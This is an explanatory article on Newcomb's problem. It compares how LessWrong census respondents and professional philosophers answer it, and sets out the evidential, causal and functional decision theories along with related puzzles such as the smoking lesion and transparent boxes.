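# How LessWrong members answer Newcomb's problem, and how philosophers compare

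## Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the field that asks how a rational person should choose. A predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing people's choices sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left it empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The person chooses after the predictor has set up the boxes and left, and knows all of this.

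| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Most professional philosophers who pick an answer would take both boxes, but members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, overwhelmingly say they would take only one.

### Where the puzzle came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), they were at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation, then introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".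 He returned to it in 1974 and in a 1993 book, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008).

Martin Gardner described the puzzle in his *Scientific American* mathematics column in 1973 and received an enormous number of letters. Nozick agreed to read them, and Gardner printed Nozick's response in the magazine in 1974, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory.

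In Nozick's version, the chooser has "enormous confidence" in the predictor because it has already predicted many choices correctly, and it will "almost certainly" have foreseen whatever the chooser does. Nozick gave no percentage for its accuracy. He suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology. He also closed a loophole by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects someone to decide by a random event, such as a coin toss.

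The predictor is highly reliable but need not be infallible. Some people think the difference matters a good deal, because an infallible predictor would make two of the four outcomes in the table impossible, and the choice would then seem to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports this view but calls it an oversimplification, since even then a person who took one box would have done better by taking both.

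### Two arguments from the same table

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose, and treat the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Someone who takes one box then has a 99% chance of finding the $1,000,000. Someone who takes both has a 1% chance. The expected values are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

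One-boxing comes out ahead even if the predictor is much less accurate than that. If *p* is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. The two choices are worth the same, $500,500, when *p* is 0.5005, and one-boxing is worth more whenever *p* is higher. The threshold is so close to 50% because the guaranteed $1,000 is only a thousandth of the $1,000,000 prize.

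Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation, got .5005, and thought the problem was solved. Nozick pointed out that the figure holds only if each extra dollar matters to the chooser as much as the last. Someone who would be nearly as happy with $100,000 as with $1,000,000 would have a different cutoff. But this hardly changes the result when the predictor is as good as Nozick's.

The second argument doesn't use the predictor's accuracy. The $1,000,000 is already either in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. For any given probability that the box is full, two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better whether or not the box is full. Nozick imagined an onlooker who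 has spent a week looking into the opaque box through a clear panel on its far side. Whether the onlooker sees $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a student who argues that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His argument fails because studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance reasoning therefore needs a condition on when it applies, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what that condition is.

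Many of the letter writers proposed that dominance applies only when the act tells us nothing about which state of the world obtains. In Newcomb's problem the act tells us a great deal, so under this rule the dominance argument for taking both boxes fails. Nozick had considered and rejected the same rule in his original essay, using cases like that of a man who does not know whether S or T is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarly life. T had neither. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to playing professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be a sign that S was his father and that he will die young. The choice changes the man's estimate of who his father is but has no influence on the fact. Nozick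 concluded that dominance holds as long as the act does not *affect* the state, however much it reveals about it, and on that basis favoured taking both boxes.

Nozick was careful about how much the case proved. He warned that we cannot simply decide an unclear example the same way as a clear one, because whatever makes it less clear might also be a reason to decide it differently.

### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

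Philosophers turned the two arguments into two general theories, and writers connected with LessWrong later added a third. Under all three, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, one multiplies the value of each outcome that might follow if one took that act by the outcome's probability, then adds up the results. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement between the theories to the word "if" in this calculation.

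Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the best expected outcome. It uses ordinary conditional probability to assess each act. A person supposes she has just learned that she did it, updates all her beliefs, and looks at how good the world then seems. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) described the rule as doing whatever one would be glad to hear one had done. Learning that she had taken only one box would make it 99% likely that the opaque box was full. As worked out above, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their passage on EDT, but this is a slip, since they later get $990,000 from the same numbers.) The rule fails only when a person is already certain what she will do, because she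 cannot update on an act to which she gives probability zero.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which developed in response to Newcomb's problem, holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. In a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested using a different probability in the calculation: how likely it is that the box *would* be full if one *were* to take it alone. Taking a box doesn't change a prediction already made, so this is just the probability that the box is full, and it is the same for two-boxing. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the idea in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential one. Lewis and others later built versions that don't use such conditionals, and they all recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

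The CDT calculation repeats the dominance argument, with *q* standing for whatever the chooser believes about the opaque box. A person who expects to take both boxes, and so thinks the opaque one is 99% likely to be empty, compares $10,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. A person who expects to take only the opaque box, and so thinks it is 99% likely to be full, compares $990,000 with $991,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in either case, so it is the right choice under CDT. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so people who choose by CDT nearly always leave with $1,000.

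If the predictor has not yet examined the player, a firm resolution to take one box would cause it to put the money in, so CDT recommends making that resolution. Causal decision theorists accept this, but add that once the predictor has left, there is no longer a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

According to functional decision theory (FDT), people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336 because they are computing the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an accurate predictor the same way, with its model of the chooser's reasoning and the chooser's own deliberation as two runs of one procedure. When a follower of FDT considers taking both boxes,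 she imagines the procedure concluding "take both", which changes both her act and the earlier prediction. She compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one.

EDT and FDT therefore recommend the same choice on this problem, based on the same figures. They disagree in cases built like Nozick's story of the unknown father. The best known is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. By the usual reading of EDT, a person who would enjoy smoking should still refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT recommends smoking. So does FDT, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and is merely correlated with smoking. Some evidentialists dispute the usual reading of EDT, arguing that a person who notices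 her own craving already has the evidence, and that lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a version of EDT amended in this way recommends smoking, but also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

FDT has a technical gap that CDT does not. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means imagining that a mathematical truth is false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Their formal version assumes that the agent is given a correct map of what depends on the procedure's output, and they say that constructing such a map is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The map is easy to draw for Newcomb's problem, because the prediction tracks the choice by stipulation.

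FDT grew out of timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky wrote up in 2010, and updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. The central idea of all three is that an agent chooses for every place where its reasoning is run or modelled. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* calls theories of this kind "logical decision theories".

### LessWrong and the Sequences

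LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum whose stated purpose is "refining the art of human rationality". It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early 2009, in February according to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, or in early March according to the EA Forum, a sister site for people interested in effective charity. According to the same LessWrong page, he had found it hard to make progress on AI safety alone and hoped to teach a larger group the habits of thought he believed the work required.

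The new site started with the essays Yudkowsky had been posting almost daily to Overcoming Bias, on probability, bias, language, physics and ethics. Readers call them the Sequences because they fall into series meant to be read in order. The edited collection is *Rationality: A-Z*, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. For years the Sequences were the closest thing the community had to a shared syllabus. Activity on the site peaked between 2011 and 2013.

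In one of these essays, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the predictor Omega, a name LessWrong writers have used ever since. Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has played the game 100 times before witnesses and has been right every time. Yudkowsky says that the dominant view among decision theorists is to take both boxes, but he argues against it on the ground that rational agents should win. He also says he has worked out a theory that recommends taking one box, but that explaining it would require a small book. The long paper on TDT followed two years later.

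Yudkowsky posted the essay on 31 January 2008, a year before LessWrong existed. Members later reposted it for discussion in a series called Rerunning the Sequences. A suggested reading order from 2011 linked to it, and the site's welcome threads did so repeatedly from late 2011 to the end of 2014. Some members already knew the puzzle from elsewhere, but a person who joined in those years and read what the regulars recommended would very likely have come across it in Yudkowsky's essay, which argues for taking one box.

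## What LessWrong members answered in censuses and polls

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong readers in most years since 2009, in what the site calls its census. Most questions are about demographics, politics and religion, but respondents also estimate some probabilities, such as the chance of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. The 2012 and 2013 censuses also included Newcomb's problem.

| Answer | 2012 | 2013 |
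|---|---|---|
| One box | 726 (61.4%) | 1,036 (63.3%) |
| Two boxes | 78 (6.6%) | 119 (7.3%) |
| Not sure | 53 (4.5%) | 103 (6.3%) |
| Don't understand (2013: or prefer not to answer) | 86 (7.3%) | 92 (5.6%) |
| No answer | 240 (20.3%) | 287 (17.5%) |
| **One-boxers' share of those who chose a side** | **90.3%** | **89.7%** |

Unlike LessWrong members, philosophers lean toward two-boxing. In 2020, 39% of them endorsed two-boxing and 31% one-boxing, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. On LessWrong in 2012, fewer people endorsed two-boxing than said they didn't understand the problem.

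The 90% figure leaves out about three in ten respondents, who were unsure, did not understand the problem or gave no answer. Even if all of them would have taken both boxes, one-boxers would still make up more than 60% of respondents in each census.

Most people who skipped Newcomb's problem probably weren't avoiding it in particular. In 2013, 287 people left it blank, while 286 skipped a question on whether they were effective altruists and 277 skipped one on whether they wanted to start a business. In 2012, exactly as many people skipped Newcomb's problem as skipped a question on whether torturing one person is worse than putting a dust speck in the eye of each of a vast number of people. The surveys were long, and many people seem to have skipped many questions in a row.

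### Which censuses included the problem

Three write-ups of LessWrong censuses give no figures for Newcomb's problem: *Survey Results* (2009), the published results for 2011 (1,090 people) and *2014 Survey Results* (1,503 people). However, the 2009 write-up, which covers the first census, omits a few questions that the organiser could not work out how to analyse. Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein later gathered all the polls on Newcomb's problem they could find. Only two were annual LessWrong surveys, according to the LessWrong post summarising their findings, *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*.

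Most later censuses were much smaller. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, lists 3,083 responses in 2016, about 300 in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. The draft census in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* has sections on probability, politics and "traditional" questions, among others, but none on decision theory.

The 2012 and 2013 figures are more than a decade old and a poor guide to what LessWrong members think now. Only about 31% of the people who answered the question in 2023 said they had taken an earlier census.

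### Answers to related puzzles

The 2009 census did include a harder puzzle about Omega, called the Counterfactual Mugging. Omega tosses a coin, it comes up tails, and Omega asks you for some money. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid you a much larger sum, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Of the 124 people who answered, 53 (42.7%) said they would pay and 71 said they would refuse.

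Paying and one-boxing are both profitable on average as policies. But someone who pays in the Counterfactual Mugging already knows that she has lost the coin toss and will get nothing back, whereas a one-boxer expects to find $1,000,000. The 2009 sample was small and came three years before the first Newcomb figures, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that nine in ten members would apply the same reasoning to every problem involving a predictor.

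The Prisoner's Dilemma is also closely related to Newcomb's problem. Defecting dominates, as two-boxing does, because each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. But both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, and if they reason in the same way, one player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

In 2009, 96 of 133 respondents (72.2%) said they would cooperate with another LessWrong reader in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only 42% of 126 would cooperate in what the site calls the "true" Prisoner's Dilemma, where the other player is a robot that wants nothing but paperclips. In the 2012 census, 341 people chose to defect in the "true" version, 316 chose to cooperate, and 297 were unsure. At least 410 of that year's 726 one-boxers did not say they would cooperate. They weren't necessarily inconsistent, because Newcomb's problem stipulates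 that Omega predicts the chooser, while a paperclip-making robot might reason differently from a human. The drop from 72% to 42% fits that explanation, but people may also have cared more about a fellow reader than about a robot.

### How confident the one-boxers were

A census answer shows which choice a person would make but not how sure she is that it's rational. Someone who thinks two-boxing is probably correct might still take only one box, because she would lose far more than $1,000 if she two-boxed and was wrong. In *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, Carl Shulman (2013) wanted to know how much of LessWrong's one-boxing majority was due to this caution.

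The argument works as follows. Suppose a person gives credence *c* to the theories that recommend one-boxing and 1 − *c* to those that recommend two-boxing, and that she weighs what is at stake under each theory by her credence in it. Suppose also that the predictor never errs. If the one-boxing theories are right, taking one box is better by $999,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000. If causal decision theory is right, taking both is better by $1,000. One-boxing is the better bet when

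*c* × $999,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which simplifies to *c* > 0.001. A credence of just over 0.1% in one-boxing is enough. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold barely moves, to about 0.102%.

So low a threshold comes from Nozick's choice of prizes. If the opaque box can hold *r* times as much as the transparent one, and the predictor never errs, the credence needed is 1/*r*:

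| Ratio of the prizes | Possible prize in the opaque box | Credence in one-boxing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 : 1 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 : 1 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 2 : 1 | $2,000 | 50% |
| 1.25 : 1 | $1,250 | 80% |
| 1.01 : 1 | $1,010 | 99% |

Shulman gave the example of someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the one-boxing theories are right. This person might take one box at a ratio of 1,000 to 1 but both boxes at 2 to 1. Evidential decision theory with a perfect predictor recommends one-boxing at both ratios, and causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at both.

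Shulman therefore measured readers' confidence indirectly, through a poll in the comments. He asked for the lowest ratio at which they would take one box, with "none" for people who never would. In reply to a question, he told them to keep the transparent box at $1,000. The lower the ratio a person would accept, the more confident she must be in one-boxing.

Shulman reported in a follow-up post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, that a majority gave answers implying at least 99% confidence in one-boxing, and 77% implied at least 80%. If most members had been hedging, they would have wanted a much larger prize before giving up the $1,000. Caution might explain a few of the one-boxers in the census, but it does not look like the main reason for the majority.

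Shulman called the poll a weak test, with good reason. He gave percentages without saying how many people had voted, and early in the voting a single person made up 8% of the total. Some answers were also odd. At one point five people had said they would take one box even at a ratio of 1 to 1. That is a bad choice however confident someone is in one-boxing, because the opaque box holds at most $1,000 and the transparent box is certain to hold $1,000.

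Commenters suggested that some of these voters may have meant they would one-box at any ratio above 1 to 1. One commenter defended a simple rule of always taking one box, because a fallible predictor would find such a person easier to predict, but dropped the defence after noticing that "one-box when the opaque box could hold more" was just as simple. Another complained that people on the site had come to applaud one-boxing even when the reason for it no longer applied. Whichever explanation is right, some of the most confident voters were probably not reporting a carefully weighed probability.

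Converting ratios to confidence also requires an almost perfect predictor. The description Shulman quoted made the predictor infallible, but at least one commenter assumed an error rate of about 1%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the ratio is 1.01 to 1, the expected value under evidential decision theory is $999.90 for one-boxing and $1,010.10 for two-boxing. Even someone certain of that theory should then take both boxes unless the ratio is above about 1.02 to 1. Voters who pictured a slightly fallible predictor could therefore have given a higher ratio even if they were completely confident.

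### Whether hedging between theories makes sense

The argument from uncertainty would also challenge two-boxers. By the formula above, anyone who hedges and still takes both boxes at 1,000 to 1 must be more than 99.9% sure that two-boxing is right. Shulman noted that the majority for two-boxing among decision theorists, 19 to 8 in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, was far too narrow to justify that much confidence. A commenter replied that two-boxers may already have accounted for their uncertainty, in which case they must be very certain. Or they may not hedge between theories at all, and just follow the one they think is best.

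Another commenter had worked out an awkward consequence of hedging while writing a paper with the philosopher William MacAskill, which they left half-finished when they found that Nozick had already considered the basic idea. The person who gives one-boxing a 10% chance of being right takes one box in a Newcomb problem at 1,000 to 1 and both boxes in another at 2 to 1. Evidentialists think her second choice is wrong and causal decision theorists think her first is, so the pair of choices is wrong according to both theories. The commenter counted this against the theories, but someone who already trusted one of them could as easily count it against hedging.

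Shulman later helped develop the case for hedging in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, a paper co-written with MacAskill, Vallinder and others. They argue that an altruistic person who is unsure whether evidential or causal decision theory is correct should follow evidential decision theory when the two conflict, even if she thinks causal decision theory is significantly more likely to be right. Their argument starts from the same principle as the LessWrong poll, that a theory on which much more is at stake should get more weight than its probability alone would give it.

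### Who answered, and what they were answering

Census respondents chose to take part, and no one knows how well they represent LessWrong. In 2012 the organiser thought they were only a small sample of the people who could fairly be called members, since some who were closely involved in the community never heard about the survey. About 1,390 accounts had written ten or more comments by then, but only around 600 respondents had ever commented or posted. Many of the commenters who didn't respond may have left the site.

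Among census respondents, 46% in 2012 and 49% in 2013 read LessWrong but had never posted or commented. Nearly 40% of the 2012 respondents gave computing as their profession, and 3% gave philosophy.

The results from the two years are similar, but the second isn't an independent check on the first. In 2013, 39% of respondents said they had taken an earlier census, so many of them were probably giving the same answer again.

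The 2012 write-up tests whether time in the community goes with belief in God, aliens and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but not whether it goes with one-boxing. The totals do show that one-boxing was not confined to members who had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays. That year, 726 people took one box and 509 said they had read about three-quarters or more of the Sequences. Even if all 509 were one-boxers, at least 200 other one-boxers had read less. However, someone who has read very little of the Sequences may still have come across the essay about Newcomb's problem.

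Respondents may also have had different versions of the puzzle in mind. The published results list the answer options but not how accurate the predictor is or how much money is in the boxes. In the discussion of Oesterheld and Treutlein's collection, one LessWrong member said that his answer changed with how the problem was presented, and suggested that many polls really measure whether people think they can fool Omega. Someone replied that academic decision theorists understand that they can't, and most of them take both boxes anyway. That is a good answer about specialists, but it doesn't show how a casual reader understood a single line in a long questionnaire.

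Neither census included a question about people's reasons or preferred decision theory, so the results don't show whether a one-boxer was an evidentialist, a follower of FDT or someone simply attracted by the $1,000,000.

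## Why members take one box or two

Members have explained their choices in posts and comments since 2008. The best-known argument for one-boxing is Yudkowsky's, which he and Soares later developed into functional decision theory (FDT). Other one-boxers prefer evidential decision theory, and a small minority of members defends taking both boxes.

### The argument from winning

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky proposes looking first at who leaves with the most money, then working out from that what "reasonable" ought to mean. Philosophers usually start by deciding what a reasonable choice is, then observe that reasonable people leave with only $1,000. Yudkowsky thinks people should drop a way of reasoning that reliably earns $1,000 where another earns $1,000,000. Winning need not be selfish, since someone who cares about other people wins when those people do well.

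Yudkowsky quotes a reply from the philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory. In it, Rachel, who took the extra $1,000, talks to Irene, who refused it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type who refuses, because that type gets better options. She still thinks that taking the $1,000 is right whatever type a person is. Yudkowsky answers that it makes sense to envy someone's genes or cheerful temperament, but Rachel envies only a choice, which she could have made herself.

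This answer works only if the prediction would also have been different if Rachel had chosen differently. Her box was already empty, so if she had copied Irene's act and nothing else had changed, she would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky granted that the essay was not a knockdown criticism of CDT.

In defending functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares object that the dominance argument changes a person's act while keeping the prediction the same, even though both come from the same decision procedure. They compare this to imagining that a calculator displays 3159 while the sum is still 7336. A two-boxer who gets $1,000 from a perfect predictor will say that she would have got nothing by taking one box, but she is then imagining that a perfect predictor made a mistake. They also argue that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between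 the theories.

The question came out of Yudkowsky's work on AI. A program that can rewrite its own code can easily commit itself in advance. If it follows CDT and foresees that it might face Newcomb's problem, it will rewrite itself to take one box, because CDT favours committing before the prediction. It might also expect to face problems of this kind without knowing their details, and would then need a general disposition that does well in them. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether anyone could specify that disposition formally. The predictor is also more plausible when the player is a program, since anyone who can read or run the program's code may be able to work out what it will do.

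Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use. According to CDT, people should stop using it for future problems of this kind but keep using it for any already under way. Joyce and some other causal decision theorists accept that CDT implies this and don't regard it as a fault.

Some members say a combination of these points persuaded them. A commenter on *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* listed several that had led them to one-box, including the idea that the best theory is the one that wins in as many realistic situations as possible, and the discovery that a theory could win in Newcomb's problem without giving the wrong answer about the smoking lesion.

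Others appeal to higher stakes. Yudkowsky imagines a daughter with a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box might hold one with a 95% chance. A commenter in a 2013 LessWrong thread, *Why one-box?*, wrote, "There are no two-boxers in foxholes". These examples make losing vivid, but a two-boxer can still say that the better serum is either in the opaque box or not, and that leaving the other one behind cannot help.

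### Whether the problem is rigged

Causal decision theorists have long replied that the predictor rewards irrational people. If so, the fact that one-boxers get rich is not evidence that they chose well.

Yudkowsky agrees that some games would be rigged in this way. A powerful being might reward people for having a certain gene, or pay them only if they chose an option because it came last in English alphabetical order. But in Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on which decision someone makes, not on how she makes it. Omega fills the box for anyone it expects to take one box, whether she follows FDT, is an evidentialist or is merely superstitious.

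Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who does what the copy does. The punishment would depend only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent would always be punished and followers of other theories might not be.

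Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, raises a more basic difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Causal decision theorists can accept that a fair outcome should depend only on the agent's behaviour and still deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent has no control over by the time she chooses. Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge that Omega rewards a particular way of thinking, but it doesn't show that the contents of the box depend on the choice in the sense that matters, which is what the two sides disagree about.

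### One-boxers who prefer evidential decision theory

Evidentialists favor taking one box because people who do so nearly always find $1,000,000 in it. They don't need to suppose that a decision procedure has a different output.

A long comment in *Why one-box?*, which another commenter attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, defends this approach. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma played against one's own reflection. Defecting is better whatever the reflection does, so by the dominance argument one should defect. This is plainly bad advice, because the reflection will defect too. Anyone who rejects the argument there but accepts it in Newcomb's problem needs to explain the difference. The natural explanation is that a person causes her reflection but not an earlier prediction. The commenter asks why causation or the order of events should matter in this way, and had never come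 across a good answer.

The commenter also argues that a person should compare only outcomes she considers possible, but CDT includes outcomes that contradict what she knows about the predictor. The intuition for CDT may simply reflect the world people live in, where a decision matters almost entirely through what it causes. CDT works well enough there and is easier to use than EDT, which requires an accurate picture of one's own mind.

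Christiano called the sophisticated version of this view UDT, the name of one of FDT's predecessors. Another commenter objected that UDT does not use ordinary conditional probability and that the EDT in philosophy journals "just barely one-boxes". This commenter thought it was a historical accident that philosophers came to regard EDT as the theory that recommends one-boxing. So some members who speak favourably of EDT may mean a theory quite close to FDT.

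The disagreement is clearer over medical Newcomb problems, such as the smoking lesion, in which a physical condition takes the place of the predictor. *Did EDT get it right all along?* reports that most people on LessWrong, including Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, favoured the equivalent of two-boxing in such cases, but the post itself defends the equivalent of one-boxing. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* similarly defends the evidential answer to Newcomb's Soda, in which a soda that a person has already drunk influences which ice cream she will choose. Its recommendation can change if the present subject knows of a link between the soda and the ice cream that earlier subjects did not know about.

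Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a poor test of EDT. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers use a blackmail case instead.

In this case, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. The predictor explains all this in the letter.

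| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 |
| She would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter arrives, she loses $1,000,000 |

A woman who follows EDT and has received the letter will pay. Given the letter, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is *t*, being someone who pays costs her an extra (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average, and only ensures that the letter arrives when there are no termites. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

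This is a stronger objection than the smoking lesion because it works even if the woman understands her own motives perfectly. It is especially awkward for an evidentialist who one-boxes because one-boxers get rich, since people who pay here end up poorer on average than people who refuse. The evidentialist can reply that, among people who receive the letter, only those who pay have sound houses. But then she is judging the choice by how letter recipients do, rather than by how each kind of person does overall.

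### Two full boxes in plain sight

EDT and FDT also disagree when both boxes are transparent. In this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Gary Drescher, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the person will leave the $1,000 behind *when she sees both boxes full*. Suppose she looks and sees the $1,000,000.

EDT now recommends taking both boxes. She can see the contents, so her choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both for the same reason.

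FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Its follower doesn't just ask what to do with the boxes in front of her. She asks what her procedure should output when it encounters two full boxes, and remembers that the predictor has already worked out the answer. Assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty. Her expected payoffs are:

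- If her procedure takes one box on seeing both full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- If it takes both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The $1,000 in the first sum is for the times when the predictor wrongly expects her to take both boxes and leaves the second one empty. The second sum is low because someone who takes both will usually find the second box empty.

The obvious objection is that she can see the money. The $11,000 figure is an average over cases, and in most of them the second box is empty, but she knows that hers is full. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of EDT and CDT would commit to leaving the $1,000 if warned beforehand, and that a person who can predictably act as if she had made the commitment doesn't need to make it. They add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, which is a strange thing for a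 rational person to want.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare Newcomb's problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing, yet many people think she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two problems have the same structure and that people's intuitions differ because of how the stories are told. But part of the reason may be that the hitchhiker owes the driver something for saving her life, while nobody owes the predictor anything.

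Some writers try to get the same result without FDT. If the predictor works by simulating the chooser, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that this uncertainty changes many of the answers decision theories give, because people have to reason without knowing exactly where they are in the scenario. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that the same uncertainty would lead followers of both EDT and CDT to leave the $1,000 and get the $1 million.

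A probability of about 0.1% that she is the simulation is enough to justify taking one box. If she is the simulation, taking one box gives her real self about $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. This argument works only if the predictor uses a simulation that could be her, rather than a questionnaire or statistics about similar people, and if the simulated person cares what the real one receives.

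### The case for both boxes

The most careful defence of two-boxing in *Why one-box?* comes from the thread's author, who was drawn to both sides and denied being a two-boxer. The defence distinguishes the best *decision* from the best *kind of agent* to be. Two-boxers agree that the kind of people who one-box end up richer, but ask how much of the money came from the decision itself. A one-boxer has $1,000,000 because of what she was like when the predictor examined her, and her decision to take one box then cost her $1,000. So two-boxers mean the usual thing by winning, but they credit a decision only with what it causes.

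Two-boxers can accept much of what the majority believes. They favour committing to one box before the prediction, and they agree that a programmer who has to submit code to play the game should submit code that takes one box. They disagree only in saying that a person who has not committed and is now facing the boxes should take both.

The thread's author gave an example to show that this isn't contradictory. A player picks a colour and then a number from 1 to 4, and receives that many dollars. Red adds nothing. Blue adds $5, but the game then counts her number as 1. The best number is 4, yet the best colour is blue, because blue earns $6 and red at most $4. (The comment gives 1 as the best number, apparently by mistake.) Similarly, it might be best to be the kind of agent that later makes a worse decision.

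Many replies said that a person's decision can't be separated from the kind of person they are. Decisions don't "fall out of the sky uncaused", as several people put it. They come from the brain that the predictor examined, so someone who takes both boxes was already the kind of person who would. One commenter compared trying to separate the two to submitting one program and then trying to run another. A person would win the most by convincing the predictor that they would take one box and then taking both, but the problem is set up so that this almost never works.

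The thread's author answered that two-boxers accept that decisions have causes and that Omega can predict them. They think a person should choose by considering what her choice will cause, and it won't cause a prediction that has already been made. A commenter asked whether it would matter if Omega scanned the person's brain at the moment of decision. The author replied that it would matter only if the decision affected the scan, in which case a two-boxer would take one box.

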